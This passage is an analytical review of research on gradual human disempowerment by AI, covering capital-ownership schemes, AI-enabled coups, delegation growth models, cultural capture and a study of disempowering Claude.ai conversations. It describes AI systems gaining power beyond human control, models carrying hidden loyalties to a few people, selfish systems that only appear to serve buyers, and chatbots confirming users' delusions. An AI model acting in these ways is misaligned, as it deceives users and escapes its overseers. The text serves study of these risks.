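|---|---|---|
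| Universal basic income | Regular cash payments | By voting for politicians who tax and regulate firms |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends or services from shares the state holds | Also through the state as a shareholder, wherever the firm moves |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | Also by voting as shareholders themselves |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Particular machines | Also by redirecting or shutting down the machines |

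Alaska's sovereign wealth fund pays residents a dividend, and Norway's helps pay for public services. But the state controls the capital in such funds, so they protect people better from private owners than from their own government.

A kill switch would give people something like the power to strike. Trammell and Ho concede that the idea sounds cartoonish and would carry immense risks if governments handled it badly, but they use it to show how far control could go. A strike works when the employer can't easily replace the strikers. Likewise, the switches would have to cover machines the economy couldn't do without. They would also be useless against a government that could send obedient police to confiscate them.

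People could use a basic income to buy shares, so it isn't obvious that the state should hand out capital. Trammell and Ho offer three possible reasons to do so. People might save too little on their own. Widespread ownership might protect everyone from domination by the richest, much as the American Founders thought widespread gun ownership would protect people from an oppressive state. And a large fund could invest in private companies that small savers can't invest in themselves.

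An equal distribution of capital would not stay equal by itself. Suppose two families start with the same shares, which earn 15 per cent a year. One spends all its returns, and the other reinvests nine-tenths of them. After 20 years the second family has almost 13 times as much capital. Today such saving can also raise wages. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argues that the savings of the rich increase inequality only when capital can substitute for labour easily enough, and that advanced AI would make such substitution possible.

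Trammell and Ho also give the best reason to think that a basic income could last. Nearly every developed country makes large payments to elderly, disabled and destitute people whose work has little market value, and this need not stop. The rich might go on paying because the tax system, which their own taxes fund, punishes anyone who refuses. But pensions are a less reassuring example than they seem. Workers support them partly because they expect to grow old themselves, and most pensioners used to work. The owners of AI would have no such reason to expect to live on a basic income one day.

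All these schemes need the law to settle who owns what an AI earns. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which AI systems would run and identifiable humans would own. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. An action would have legal effect only if it carried the A-corp's digital certificate, so a court could trace an AI's actions back to a human owner even if the AI had copied itself many times or no longer existed. A tax office could presumably use the same records.

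Arbel and colleagues expect the AI managers to guard their A-corp's money and compute carefully, because they would need both to reach their goals. A-corps that let careless or disloyal AI systems spend their resources would go out of business. The survivors would pursue consistent goals, generally those of their AI managers. Human shareholders could then own a thriving company but have little say in what it did.

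### Whether ownership would keep humans in control

Beren Millidge argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) that this would happen across the whole economy. He compares humans with the landowning aristocracy at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, so they should have been ideally placed to profit from factories and railways, but within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players at best.

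Millidge gives five reasons why this could happen again:

- AI would create new forms of capital, and owning the old kind might be little help in acquiring them.
- Investors could not buy a share of everything new. Even today nobody can invest in every start-up, and most growth in a technological revolution goes to newcomers.
- Because investors can't tell in advance what a new venture is worth, they can't claim all of the gains. Some would leak to AI systems.
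- The leaks would compound as the economy grew.
- Managers know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and AI managers would increase that advantage.

The fourth reason is that the original owners' losses compound with each round of investment. If newcomers gain 1 per cent of the capital in each round, the original owners have 90 per cent left after 10 rounds and 37 per cent after 100. If newcomers gain half, which Millidge thinks is closer to what happens in real economies, the original owners have 3 per cent left after five rounds.

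But the newcomers in the Industrial Revolution were people, so humanity's share of the economy stayed at 100 per cent when landowners lost some of theirs to mill owners. Leaks reduce humanity's share only if AI systems can keep what they gain, and the law does not let an AI own property. Millidge himself sees little direct economic reason to build AI that acts independently of human wishes. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong repost, *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, replied that firms will want agents that can pursue long-term goals, just as they want such employees. That is probably true, but a firm can employ such an agent without letting it keep its earnings.

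Readers also disagreed about what happened to European nobles. One pointed out that their heirs are still very rich on average. Others replied that this counts only the families that survived, not those that lost their land to revolution, conquest or reform. Nobody in the exchange had figures for what became of a typical landowner, so the example is weak evidence either way.

The most damaging objection came from a reader who supposed that developers had solved alignment without making AI less competitive. Human owners would then have completely loyal AI managers as capable as any rival's. They would be like aristocrats who entered the Industrial Revolution with a loyal workforce of engineers and industrialists. Millidge's third and fifth reasons would lose most of their force, and little would leak to AI systems. His argument is therefore much stronger for an economy full of independent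 or disloyal AI than for one where AI does what its owners want.

Millidge's prediction is milder than his title suggests. He expects people to live better during the transition, which could last decades or centuries, and to keep political power on Earth for longer than economic power. If humanity's share of the economy fell to 1 per cent while the economy grew a thousandfold, people would still have ten times as much as before. This is relative disempowerment, which becomes absolute only if people can no longer afford or defend what they need. To prevent that, Millidge would forbid AI systems that can replicate, trade and support themselves without human control. An A-corp would partly conflict with this ban, because although humans would own it, AI systems would use it to trade and to buy their own compute.

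### Power for AI systems or for a few people

Power could pass to AI systems that no human directs. Loyal AI would keep wealth and power with humans, but possibly only with the few who direct it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines this second danger. Anyone who seized power in the past needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom could refuse. AI that could do their work would let a small group seize power without them.

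Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could come about. The head of a government or a company could deploy AI systems loyal to him personally. Developers could hide such loyalties inside systems that appeared to serve everyone. Or a small group could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at work such as strategy and cyber operations. Alignment in the narrow sense would not prevent any of these, because the systems would be doing what someone intended. Political loss could also come before economic loss, since a president could automate the army while most citizens still had jobs and paid taxes.

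The remedies differ as well. Developers need to make AI systems controllable to stop them from taking power for themselves, but stopping a few people from taking power requires limits on what those in control can order the systems to do. Davidson and his co-authors suggest building AI that refuses to help anyone seize power illegally, having independent experts look for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most capable systems. Measures against one danger can increase the other. A government that took over all AI development to keep the systems safe would also have the means to govern without its voters' support. Spreading capital widely helps prevent a small group of owners from taking power, provided that shareholders' votes influence decisions.

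Rule by a few people requires fewer new assumptions than rule by AI systems. It needs capable, obedient AI and people who want power, and history has many examples of such people. Rule by AI systems also requires that they have goals of their own, or that people gradually stop directing them. Rule by a few people could also lead to rule by AI. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* warns of a static society with a permanent ruling caste, and adds that gradual AI catastrophes would be more likely there because the powerful would have less reason to care about other people. A ruler who relied on AI for soldiers, officials and advice would have no human staff to warn him if the systems stopped serving him.

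## Tracing how humans could be displaced without anyone intending it

Humans could lose influence even if nobody is trying to take it from them, because organisations that hand decisions to AI may grow faster than those that don't. This differs from the case of a ruler who staffs his government with AI to gain power.

### How faster growth shifts control

Suppose firms that delegate most of their decisions to AI produce 5 per cent of an economy's output and all other firms produce 95 per cent, a ratio of 1 to 19. If the delegating firms grow faster by g a year, the ratio changes like this:

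ratio after t years = (1 ÷ 19) × e^(g × t)

The two groups are equal when the ratio reaches 1, which takes ln 19 ÷ g years. Since ln 19 is about 2.94, this takes about 98 years with an advantage of 3 percentage points a year and about 10 years with an advantage of 30 points.

| Growth advantage per year | Years from 5% to half of output | Years from 5% to 95% of output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 294 | 589 |
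| 3 points | 98 | 196 |
| 10 points | 29 | 59 |
| 30 points | 10 | 20 |

In this example, managers want growth, investors want returns, and customers want lower prices, but nobody wants an economy run by AI. The advantages in the table are illustrative, though, and the larger ones are hard to sustain. To reach half of all output, the delegating firms have to grow 19 times as much as their rivals, and few groups of established companies have done that in a decade.

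Delegation could spread much faster through imitation. If 5 per cent of the remaining conventional business switched to delegation every year, and delegating firms had a growth advantage of 3 points, the delegating share would reach half in about 11 years instead of 98. With no growth advantage, it would take about 13. The speed of the change therefore depends more on how readily managers copy one another than on how many cautious firms go out of business.

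Customers could limit this process. If a fifth of all spending always went to firms run by people, firms that delegate to AI could never receive more than 80 per cent. Regulators could cancel the advantage of delegating by reserving certain decisions for people or by taxing AI, but only for the firms their rules cover.

Delegation can also fail. If AI mistakes destroyed 2 per cent of the delegating firms' business each year, an advantage of 3 points would shrink to 1, and those firms would take 294 years to reach half of all business. If mistakes destroyed 4 per cent, their share would fall. Firms that use the same model might suffer the same fault at once. If such a fault halved their business just as they reached half, they would need 23 years to recover at an advantage of 3 points, but only 2.3 years at 30. Occasional accidents could therefore hold delegation back for generations if its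 advantage is small, but only a lasting rule or preference could do so if the advantage is large.

### Christiano, Hendrycks and Critch

The growth model shows which firms spread, but not how they then behave. In a passage from *What failure looks like* (2019) that *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects machine learning to increase people's ability to "get what we can measure", which could cause a "slow-rolling catastrophe". An insurer, for example, can easily measure how fast it settles claims, but not whether it paid customers what they were owed. If AI improves only the measured result, the firms that follow the measure most closely will grow. Christiano also warned that training can produce "greedy" patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence and eventually cause sudden breakdowns, so a slow decline could end abruptly.

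In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued that natural selection will act on AI systems themselves. He wrote that evolutionary pressure generally favours selfish species, that future AI systems will probably be among them, and that human extinction may follow. AI models vary, and developers build new ones from the most successful old ones, but people do much of the selecting. Dog breeders also chose which animals reproduced, and dogs became tamer than wolves. Selection would favour selfish AI mainly where nobody was choosing, or where buyers couldn't tell a system that served them from one that only seemed to.

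In 2023, AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described how automated companies could come to need only each other. In their scenario, companies automate internally to work faster, then prefer to trade with other fully automated companies because those deals also close faster. Critch and Russell call the result a "production web". Once its members buy from and sell to only one another, they no longer need people as workers or customers and have no commercial reason to protect them.

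A production web changes the calculation because the advantage of being automated grows with the number of automated partners. Suppose the advantage is 30 percentage points multiplied by the delegating firms' share of output, so that it is 1.5 points at a share of 5 per cent and 15 points at a half. Starting from 5 per cent, the delegating firms would take about 70 years to reach half of output but only 13 more to reach 95 per cent. Someone who extrapolated from the first 50 years would badly underestimate how fast their share would grow afterwards.

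Critch's personal estimate in 2024 was a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction, with most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. To go from 5 to 95 per cent of output in ten years through faster growth alone, delegating firms would have to grow about 59 percentage points a year faster than other firms. His timing therefore requires other firms to copy them quickly or entirely new industries to emerge.

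### What keeps societies serving people

*Gradual Disempowerment* develops these ideas into the fullest argument that step-by-step replacement could end in catastrophe. It makes six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want at present, but nothing in their nature guarantees it.
2. People keep them that way through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and also because these systems rely on human work and thought.
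3. If AI takes over the work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence in one can worsen the losses in the others.
6. If they all drift together, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and eventually the ability to feed and protect themselves.

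The second claim refers to two kinds of alignment, explicit and implicit. Explicit alignment includes votes, strikes, boycotts, donations and purchases made on principle. Implicit alignment doesn't require such intentions. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas all want to earn a living, and she can pay for it because somebody wants her work too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and labour has received about 60 per cent of GDP for more than a century. People have therefore done most of the work and, through their spending, decided what most of it was for.

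Many of the explicit controls depend on the implicit ones. A strike fails if the employer doesn't need the strikers, and a boycott fails if the boycotters have little money to withhold. So people could lose several safeguards at once, even if the law still guaranteed them all.

The argument depends most on the third claim, which is hard to test. *Gradual Disempowerment* acknowledges that nobody has seen a society without implicit alignment, so the nearest evidence comes from states that depend on oil revenue. Reliance on people's work can also protect them very poorly. Slave plantations depended entirely on the people they enslaved, but owners used law and violence to stop them withholding their labour. The paper answers that past systems, however cruel, needed people and tended to collapse if they failed to support basic human needs. Meeting basic needs is a much lower standard than giving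 people what they want. This suggests that legal and political rights have protected people more than the argument allows, and that they would be worth defending even after labour had lost its value.

### Four pressures on one company

*Gradual Disempowerment* identifies four pressures to adopt AI in the economy. They could act in turn on an imaginary home insurer that starts with 100 claims handlers, each deciding ten claims a day.

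Competitive pressure drives the first step. A rival lets AI approve claims, settles them overnight and cuts its premiums. The insurer's directors would prefer to keep people in charge, but they are losing customers, so they let AI make the decisions and keep five handlers to review them. Each handler now has 200 claims a day to review, which leaves 2.4 minutes per claim. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, human review gives real control only if the reviewers have good information, enough time to study it, and both the power and the practical means to change a decision. The five handlers still have the power to change decisions, but they approve nearly everything because they don't have time to study the claims.

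The new company can also expand faster. After a storm, it rents more computing power in an afternoon, whereas the old company would have needed months to recruit and train more handlers. Investors therefore put their money into insurers that can expand this quickly.

Regulation also favours the machines, through what the paper calls governance gaps. The insurer pays social contributions on each handler's wages and must follow rules on working hours and safety, but few equivalent charges or rules apply to its AI. A handler would therefore cost more than an AI that did equally good work at the same basic price.

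The last pressure is anticipatory disinvestment, in which people stop investing in skills they expect machines to replace. Suppose a course in assessing fire damage costs a student $60,000 in fees and lost earnings and raises her pay by $5,000 a year. Over 30 years she would gain $150,000, so the course is worth taking. If she expects AI to do the work within ten years, she would gain at most $50,000, less than the course costs, so she studies something else. The insurer has stopped taking trainees for the same reason. Ten years later few people can assess a burnt house, so the company needs AI even if the AI is worse than everyone expected.

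By then AI also sets the premiums, chooses the builders and invests the reserves. The directors vote on proposals that AI has written, and a director who has doubts can't get an independent analysis. Builders and banks negotiate through their own AI agents, so the insurer loses deals when it waits for a human signature. Its trade association asks the government to drop a rule that entitles customers to appeal to a person, correctly pointing out that appeals are slow and rarely succeed.

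Customers pay lower premiums and get their money sooner, and shareholders are richer. Nobody has been deceived, and every decision was defensible at the time. But the staff can no longer strike, customers can no longer reach anyone who can use discretion, and the directors can no longer check what they approve.

### Losing a share of influence and losing the means to live

The insurer is a case of relative disempowerment, because people have lost influence while staying well off. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a relative and an absolute form for each of its three systems.

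| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People grow richer, but AI makes most decisions and most activity serves AI operations | Necessities become unaffordable, or firms stop supplying them |
| Culture | Human traditions flourish but have little effect on the wider culture | People can't understand the dominant culture, or it turns them against their own interests |
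| State | People still vote, but AI writes and carries out most policy | The state treats people as a danger to manage, under rules they can't follow without AI |

The paper compares relative cultural disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Their artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, and their cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever but remain marginal within modern states.

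Absolute disempowerment could look comfortable in some ways. Cheap AI might provide unlimited entertainment and pleasurable drugs while food, land or energy became scarce. Markets might also stop maintaining supply chains that only humans need, because humans had become a small part of demand.

The relative form follows fairly directly from widespread delegation. For the absolute form, AI systems or the people who control them would also need a motive to acquire the resources that humans live on, and human property rights would have to fail or become worthless. Otherwise, AI could run the insurer for a century, for example, without anyone going hungry. The paper's main reason for expecting worse is that human flourishing takes up a substantial part of the world's resources, so there would always be something to gain by using them differently. This would explain the motive, but it doesn't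 show that legal protection would fail.

### How culture could change what people want

*Gradual Disempowerment* treats culture, which includes beliefs, values and practices as well as art and media, as a set of variants that compete for followers. Some spread because they help people, like a good recipe or a method of settling disputes, and others spread by exploiting human weaknesses. Until now, every variant has needed living people to pass it on, which has limited the harm it could do. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, dwindled from several thousand members in the nineteenth century to a handful today. A doctrine that AI systems spread to one another would not face that limit.

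*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) distinguishes three ways AI can displace people from culture. AI can produce stories, songs and analysis; it can select what people see, as recommendation algorithms already do; and it can participate in culture as a companion, tutor or therapist with whom people work out what they believe. Sahoo considers participation the most profound of the three because people form and test their values in conversation.

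AI companions offer unlimited patience, which few people get from a friend. Users also lack the wariness they gradually developed towards spam and social media, and people who avoid AI are at a disadvantage once their friends and colleagues rely on it. *Why do we need social singularity?* cites a 2026 experiment by Nozawa and colleagues, in which children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. A child's bond with a warm robot isn't evidence about adult politics, but adults attached to an AI companion would have a personal reason to oppose a law that restricted it. The paper predicts that they will find allies among people whose jobs depend on AI, forming a bloc it calls "AI-loyalists".

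One cultural pattern has already spread partly through machines. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes presented itself as Sydney, an emotionally volatile and occasionally hostile character. Users posted their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text became available for training later models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B adopted similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting.

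Sahoo treats this as a small case of "memetic capture", in which AI displaces people from making, choosing and contesting their culture, and they can no longer recognise that this has happened. The episode fits only half of this definition, because people recognised Sydney at once, and companies now usually adjust their models to prevent a recurrence. People can evidently correct conspicuous changes, but a slow shift in what they find funny, beautiful or fair would be much harder to notice.

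It is uncertain how strong this influence could become. In the 2026 experiments that set AI against expert human persuaders, the AI's effect on attitudes had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. But an AI companion that talks to someone every day could keep renewing the effect.

### How a loss in one system weakens the others

People might hope to use a system they still control to repair one they don't. For example, governments can regulate companies, and public opinion can restrain governments. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that this influence between systems also works against people. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to influence both the law and public attitudes to smoking. Companies that have invested heavily in advanced AI have an interest in automation, and they now own most of the largest social media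 platforms, where people debate it.

Fixing one system can also move the problem elsewhere, because each fix relies more on another system that is also under pressure to automate. If the state replaces lost wages, people come to depend on it. If it protects them from AI propaganda, it gains power over what they read. Giving voters more direct control over the government would help against unresponsive officials, but any influence AI had on public opinion would then have more effect on the law.

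How far such losses grow depends on how strongly the systems are linked. Suppose every 10 per cent loss of people's economic influence reduces their political influence by 5 per cent, and vice versa. Each trip around the loop then adds an economic loss 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 times the size of the last, so an initial loss of 10 per cent grows to about 13 per cent and stops. If each 10 per cent loss instead caused an 11 per cent loss in the other system, the multiplier would be 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21, and the losses would grow until little influence was left.

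*Gradual Disempowerment* makes a good case that the links exist but doesn't estimate how strong they are. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that reinforcing effects can remain bounded, and that people's responses can dampen a disruption as well as worsen it. The argument for a runaway loss of influence is therefore incomplete without an account of how hard people would push back.

### Whether people would notice and stop it

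*Why do we need social singularity?* mainly criticises gradual accounts for describing only feedback loops that make matters worse, with society sliding towards catastrophe almost unopposed. History gives little reason to expect such passivity. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better placed to organise. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and won limits on how studios could use it.

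People might even resist the technology before it exists. The paper's "social singularity" is a break in society caused by the expectation of extremely advanced AI, with effects large enough to redirect or halt the AI's development. If a prediction of disempowerment alarmed enough people, they could then keep it from coming true.

Countries would also respond differently. The European Union has a strong tradition of protecting workers, and China's Communist Party tightly controls how companies deploy AI. According to the paper, disempowerment would therefore probably be less uniform and global than *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests.

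These are strong objections to treating the outcome as inevitable, but weaker evidence that resistance would succeed. The paper concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that a failed revolt can entrench the people in power, and that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them. The Hollywood strike also worked because studios still needed writers. As AI becomes able to do more of people's work, they lose this leverage even as their reasons for alarm grow.

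Differences between countries might not protect anyone for long either. If one of two equally large economies restricts AI and grows 3 percentage points a year more slowly as a result, after 23 years it will produce only a third of their combined output. Its citizens might have better lives and more say at home, but less influence over trade, technology and security abroad. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that the most powerful economies could end up as those whose people have the least influence.

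Sahoo gives a different reason to doubt that people would notice. People can tell when they can't find work or when their votes stop counting. But culture forms the preferences by which they judge culture, so a harmful change may feel like a change in what they want. This is plausible for some changes but nearly impossible to test, because even people's contentment would count as evidence of capture. Sahoo also underrates how often people complain about media they go on using. He says that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but cites only one work, from 2014, which can't show what happened in the following decade.

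### Whether loyal AI advisers would warn people

If everyone had a capable AI adviser that was truly on their side, it could warn them where all this delegation was leading. The warnings would help people who didn't understand the danger more than people who understood it and delegated anyway.

Suppose there are 1,000 firms, each with one owner, and delegating to AI raises a firm's profit by $10 million. Each firm that delegates also weakens human influence in ways that cost every owner $30,000. An honest adviser would tell any one owner to delegate, since she gains $10 million and loses only $30,000 from her own decision. But when all 1,000 follow this advice, each loses $30 million from the combined effect, which leaves her $20 million worse off than if none of them had delegated, even though every adviser was loyal and gave accurate warnings.

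Better advisers could change this result by negotiating an agreement among the owners and checking that everyone kept it. Bargaining among 1,000 parties takes people a lot of time and money, but AI might do it quickly and cheaply. *Gradual Disempowerment* itself proposes AI delegates that would faithfully represent people's interests, and better tools for collective bargaining. The objection is therefore serious, provided that a court or government can enforce the agreement.

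Relying on advisers would also be a form of delegation, though. A citizen who needs AI to explain the law, and a second AI to check the explanation, has no independent way to tell whether either is right. An adviser that served only a user's present wishes might also fail to point out that those wishes were slowly changing. And people might well get their advisers from the companies that profit from delegation.

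### Whether people could take their influence back

People often delegate without becoming powerless, as when passengers let a pilot fly the plane or voters let officials draft the budget. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore count people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over where civilisation is going and have permanently lost every realistic means of restoring it. Neither heavy dependence on AI nor a long interruption of human control is enough.

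They ask whether delegation can be reversed in practice, whatever the law says. To reverse it, people need the right to change the arrangement, something to replace it with, and institutions that can carry out the change. The insurer's directors still have the right, but if a tenth of its trained claims handlers leave each year and nobody replaces them, 48 per cent remain after seven years and 12 per cent after 20. If the directors then switched off the AI, the insurer would have to stop paying claims.

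This kind of loss is serious but not permanent. The company could train new handlers in a few years if it could afford to charge more than its rivals in the meantime, or if a law made every insurer train them too. But rebuilding lost skills is slow and expensive, and competition discourages any one firm from going first.

*Why do we need social singularity?* discusses lock-in, the process by which sunk costs, routines and the need to coordinate make early choices hard to undo. Its main example is the width of railway tracks, which Britain set by law in 1846. Lock-in can explain why a bad arrangement lasts, but not why it would last for ever, because locked-in choices can be reversed. In 1886, after months of joint preparation, railway companies in the American South took roughly two days to convert about 11,500 miles of track to a width compatible with the northern network.

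A loss is permanent only if something removes the means of recovery. The strongest candidate in *Gradual Disempowerment* is an automated security force that could predict opposition and suppress it before it formed, taking away revolt as a last resort. Another is an economy that could maintain and defend itself without human workers or customers. Extinction would certainly be permanent. All three involve force, or at least the ability to ignore people completely. Displacement might therefore begin peacefully and become irreversible only once someone or something could defeat any attempt to undo it.

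Even a long loss of influence would not prove that recovery was impossible. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania lost their independence in 1940 and regained it in 1991. Sienicki and Sienicki say that anyone who claims a loss is permanent has to explain why every realistic route to recovery would stay closed, and that failure to recover by a particular date isn't enough. Accounts of gradual displacement offer mechanisms, but their evidence that humans would lose influence is much better than their evidence that the loss would be permanent.

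A risk estimate should still include the gradual route. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the total into two parts:

total risk = P(catastrophe) × P(permanent loss, given catastrophe) + P(permanent loss without catastrophe)

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent, and that a catastrophe has a 20 per cent chance of causing a permanent loss. Sudden disasters then contribute 2 per cent to the risk of permanent loss. If gradual displacement adds another 3 per cent, the total is 5 per cent. Someone who considered only sudden disasters would in effect assume that the risk from gradual displacement is zero, and would miss more than half of the total.

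### What people could do about it

*Gradual Disempowerment* groups its proposals under four aims. Researchers would measure how much influence people still have in each system. Governments would limit AI's influence, for example by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenue to support human participation. Institutions would strengthen human influence through faster and more representative democratic procedures and laws that people can understand unaided. Researchers would also study how to keep a whole civilisation of people and machines aligned, which the paper calls "ecosystem alignment".

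The limits would cost money, and the more they cost, the more firms and countries would gain by evading them. According to the paper, they would probably serve mostly as stopgaps and would need international coordination. In the growth example, a rule that removed a 3-point advantage would be fairly cheap to keep, but firms and countries would constantly try to undermine one that removed a 30-point advantage, even though people would need that rule most.

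Sahoo proposes that citizens' assemblies, chosen by lot and with guaranteed places for cultural minorities, should set binding standards for AI in culture. The assemblies would work in 18-month cycles, and companies would need permission before launching any new type of cultural AI. Requiring permission would prevent some harm before it became hard to see. It would also give public bodies considerable power over what people may read, watch and talk to, which is one of the shifted burdens that *Gradual Disempowerment* warns about.

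*Gradual Disempowerment* states that "no one has a concrete plausible plan for stopping gradual human disempowerment", and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent it.

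## Checking whether human influence is already falling

People would have more time to respond to gradual displacement if they could detect it early. But most of the available figures measure how much people use AI. A manager who lets AI draft her weekly report has lost no influence if she could write the next one herself. Broader figures, such as the quarter of Anthropic's research that Claude led in August 2026 or the fifth of American firms that use AI, also don't show whether people could take the work back.

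### Separating use from lost influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* suggests tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, along with the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the amount of money it spends without supervision. It also suggests using the complexity of new laws as a rough guide to whether people still understand them. The paper leaves open how to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence, and most of its measures could rise in either case. For example, a company might let AI make every purchase while its managers could still cancel any of them.

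It helps to ask who could take a task back, what that would cost, and whether anyone ever does. The answers in this table are invented:

| Task given to AI | Who could take it back | What it would cost | Does anyone do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the drive to work | The driver | A minute with a map | Often |
| Analysing sales data that a contractor used to handle | The manager | The contractor's fee and a few weeks' delay | Occasionally |
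| Settling insurance claims after most trained handlers have left | The directors | Years of training, while cheaper rivals take customers | Never |

The driver has lost no influence. The insurer's directors are still legally in charge but have lost most of their influence over claims. A "never" in the last column is a warning sign when the cost is also high or rising. It is not proof by itself, because people seldom take back work that AI does well. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a single score for human influence doesn't show how that influence is divided among people. The score could stay level while power moved from millions of people to a few.

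People can lose a skill without losing influence. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. They can still go where they want. By the test in the table, though, they now depend on whoever runs the satellites, and doing without the satellites has become harder.

### What people hand over in conversation

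Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025 to find out how often a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs, with moral judgements that were not really their own, or with actions that went against their values. The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what a person valued, so they mostly measured the potential for these outcomes.

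Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

| Potential for | A severe case | Severe | Moderate or severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | AI confirms a delusion or invents information | 0.076% | 0.5% |
| Borrowed value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to AI | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.5% |
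| Actions against one's values | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.9% |

The figures in the last column are approximate. They are the number of conversations the researchers grouped for closer study, divided by 1.5 million. Severe cases were rare, but at this rate a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 76,000 severe cases of potential false belief a day. The risk also depended heavily on the topic. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of conversations about software development.

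Some users' messages showed that the harm had happened. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users had adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018 per cent, they had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message drafted by AI that they later regretted. Both figures probably understate the harm, because people who regret following AI's advice may never come back to say so.

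The ratings are uncertain. More than 95 per cent of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A program that always answered "mild" would pass it for every conversation except the severe ones. Small errors also matter more when cases are rare. If the model wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as a severe case of potential false belief, it would produce about 750 false alarms, two-thirds of the roughly 1,140 severe cases it found.

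Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. A shift towards riskier topics can't fully explain the rise, because rates also rose within those topics.

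A change in which conversations people rate might explain the trend. Suppose users rate 100 conversations, of which 60 are complaints about wrong answers and 5 have the potential to disempower someone. If better models cut the complaints to 20, the total falls to 60, and the share with that potential rises from 5 to 8 per cent although nothing else has changed. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude. The trend is therefore a reason to keep measuring, but weak evidence that AI's influence over individuals grew.

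Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They also favoured conversations in which they had adopted a false belief, which suggests that many had not noticed, but approval was well below average where they had acted against their own values. User ratings are therefore a poor measure of influence, and developers who train models on them could reward the wrong behaviour. However, in a test on 360 prompts written to invite disempowering answers, a scoring model of the kind developers use in training neither encouraged nor discouraged such answers much.

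All these conversations come from one developer's product, and Sharma and colleagues expect rates to vary substantially between companies because their models and users differ. They published their instructions to the classifier so that others could repeat the study. They examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether someone who let Claude write one difficult message wrote the next without help.

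The study's closest measure of how hard it would be for people to stop relying on AI comes from 3,850 conversations that showed moderate or severe dependence on it. In about a quarter of these, the user's other sources of support were absent, estranged or rejected. These users could find it very hard to give up the chatbot. The study is good evidence that AI sometimes takes over personal decisions, but it provides little evidence about whether people are losing influence over companies and governments.

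### Work that people used to give one another

Much of people's leverage comes from others needing their work. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a July survey by the polling company Ipsos, which asked 1,106 employed American adults about ten common kinds of knowledge work. One in five respondents said that AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team had previously given to a coworker or contractor. Data analysis was the most common such task, at 7.1 per cent of respondents, followed by reading work documents, at 5.7 per cent.

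Ipsos (2026) drew the respondents from a panel that it recruits by random sampling, so the result is unlikely to come from a sample of AI enthusiasts. It reports a margin of error of 3 percentage points. This survey is easy to confuse with an earlier one by the same organisations, in which, according to Futurism, 20 per cent of full-time workers said AI had taken over tasks they used to do themselves.

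If the one in five workers had each moved two hours of a 40-hour week to AI, the total would be about 1 per cent of all working hours, far less than one-fifth of the work. The survey also did not establish that any coworker had lost a job. Some may have moved on to other tasks, and contractors may have found other clients.

Workers used 66 per cent of AI output with minor edits or none, and only 6 per cent with no changes. These percentages don't show how carefully workers checked the output, because someone who verifies every figure in a correct table makes as few changes as someone who barely looks at it.

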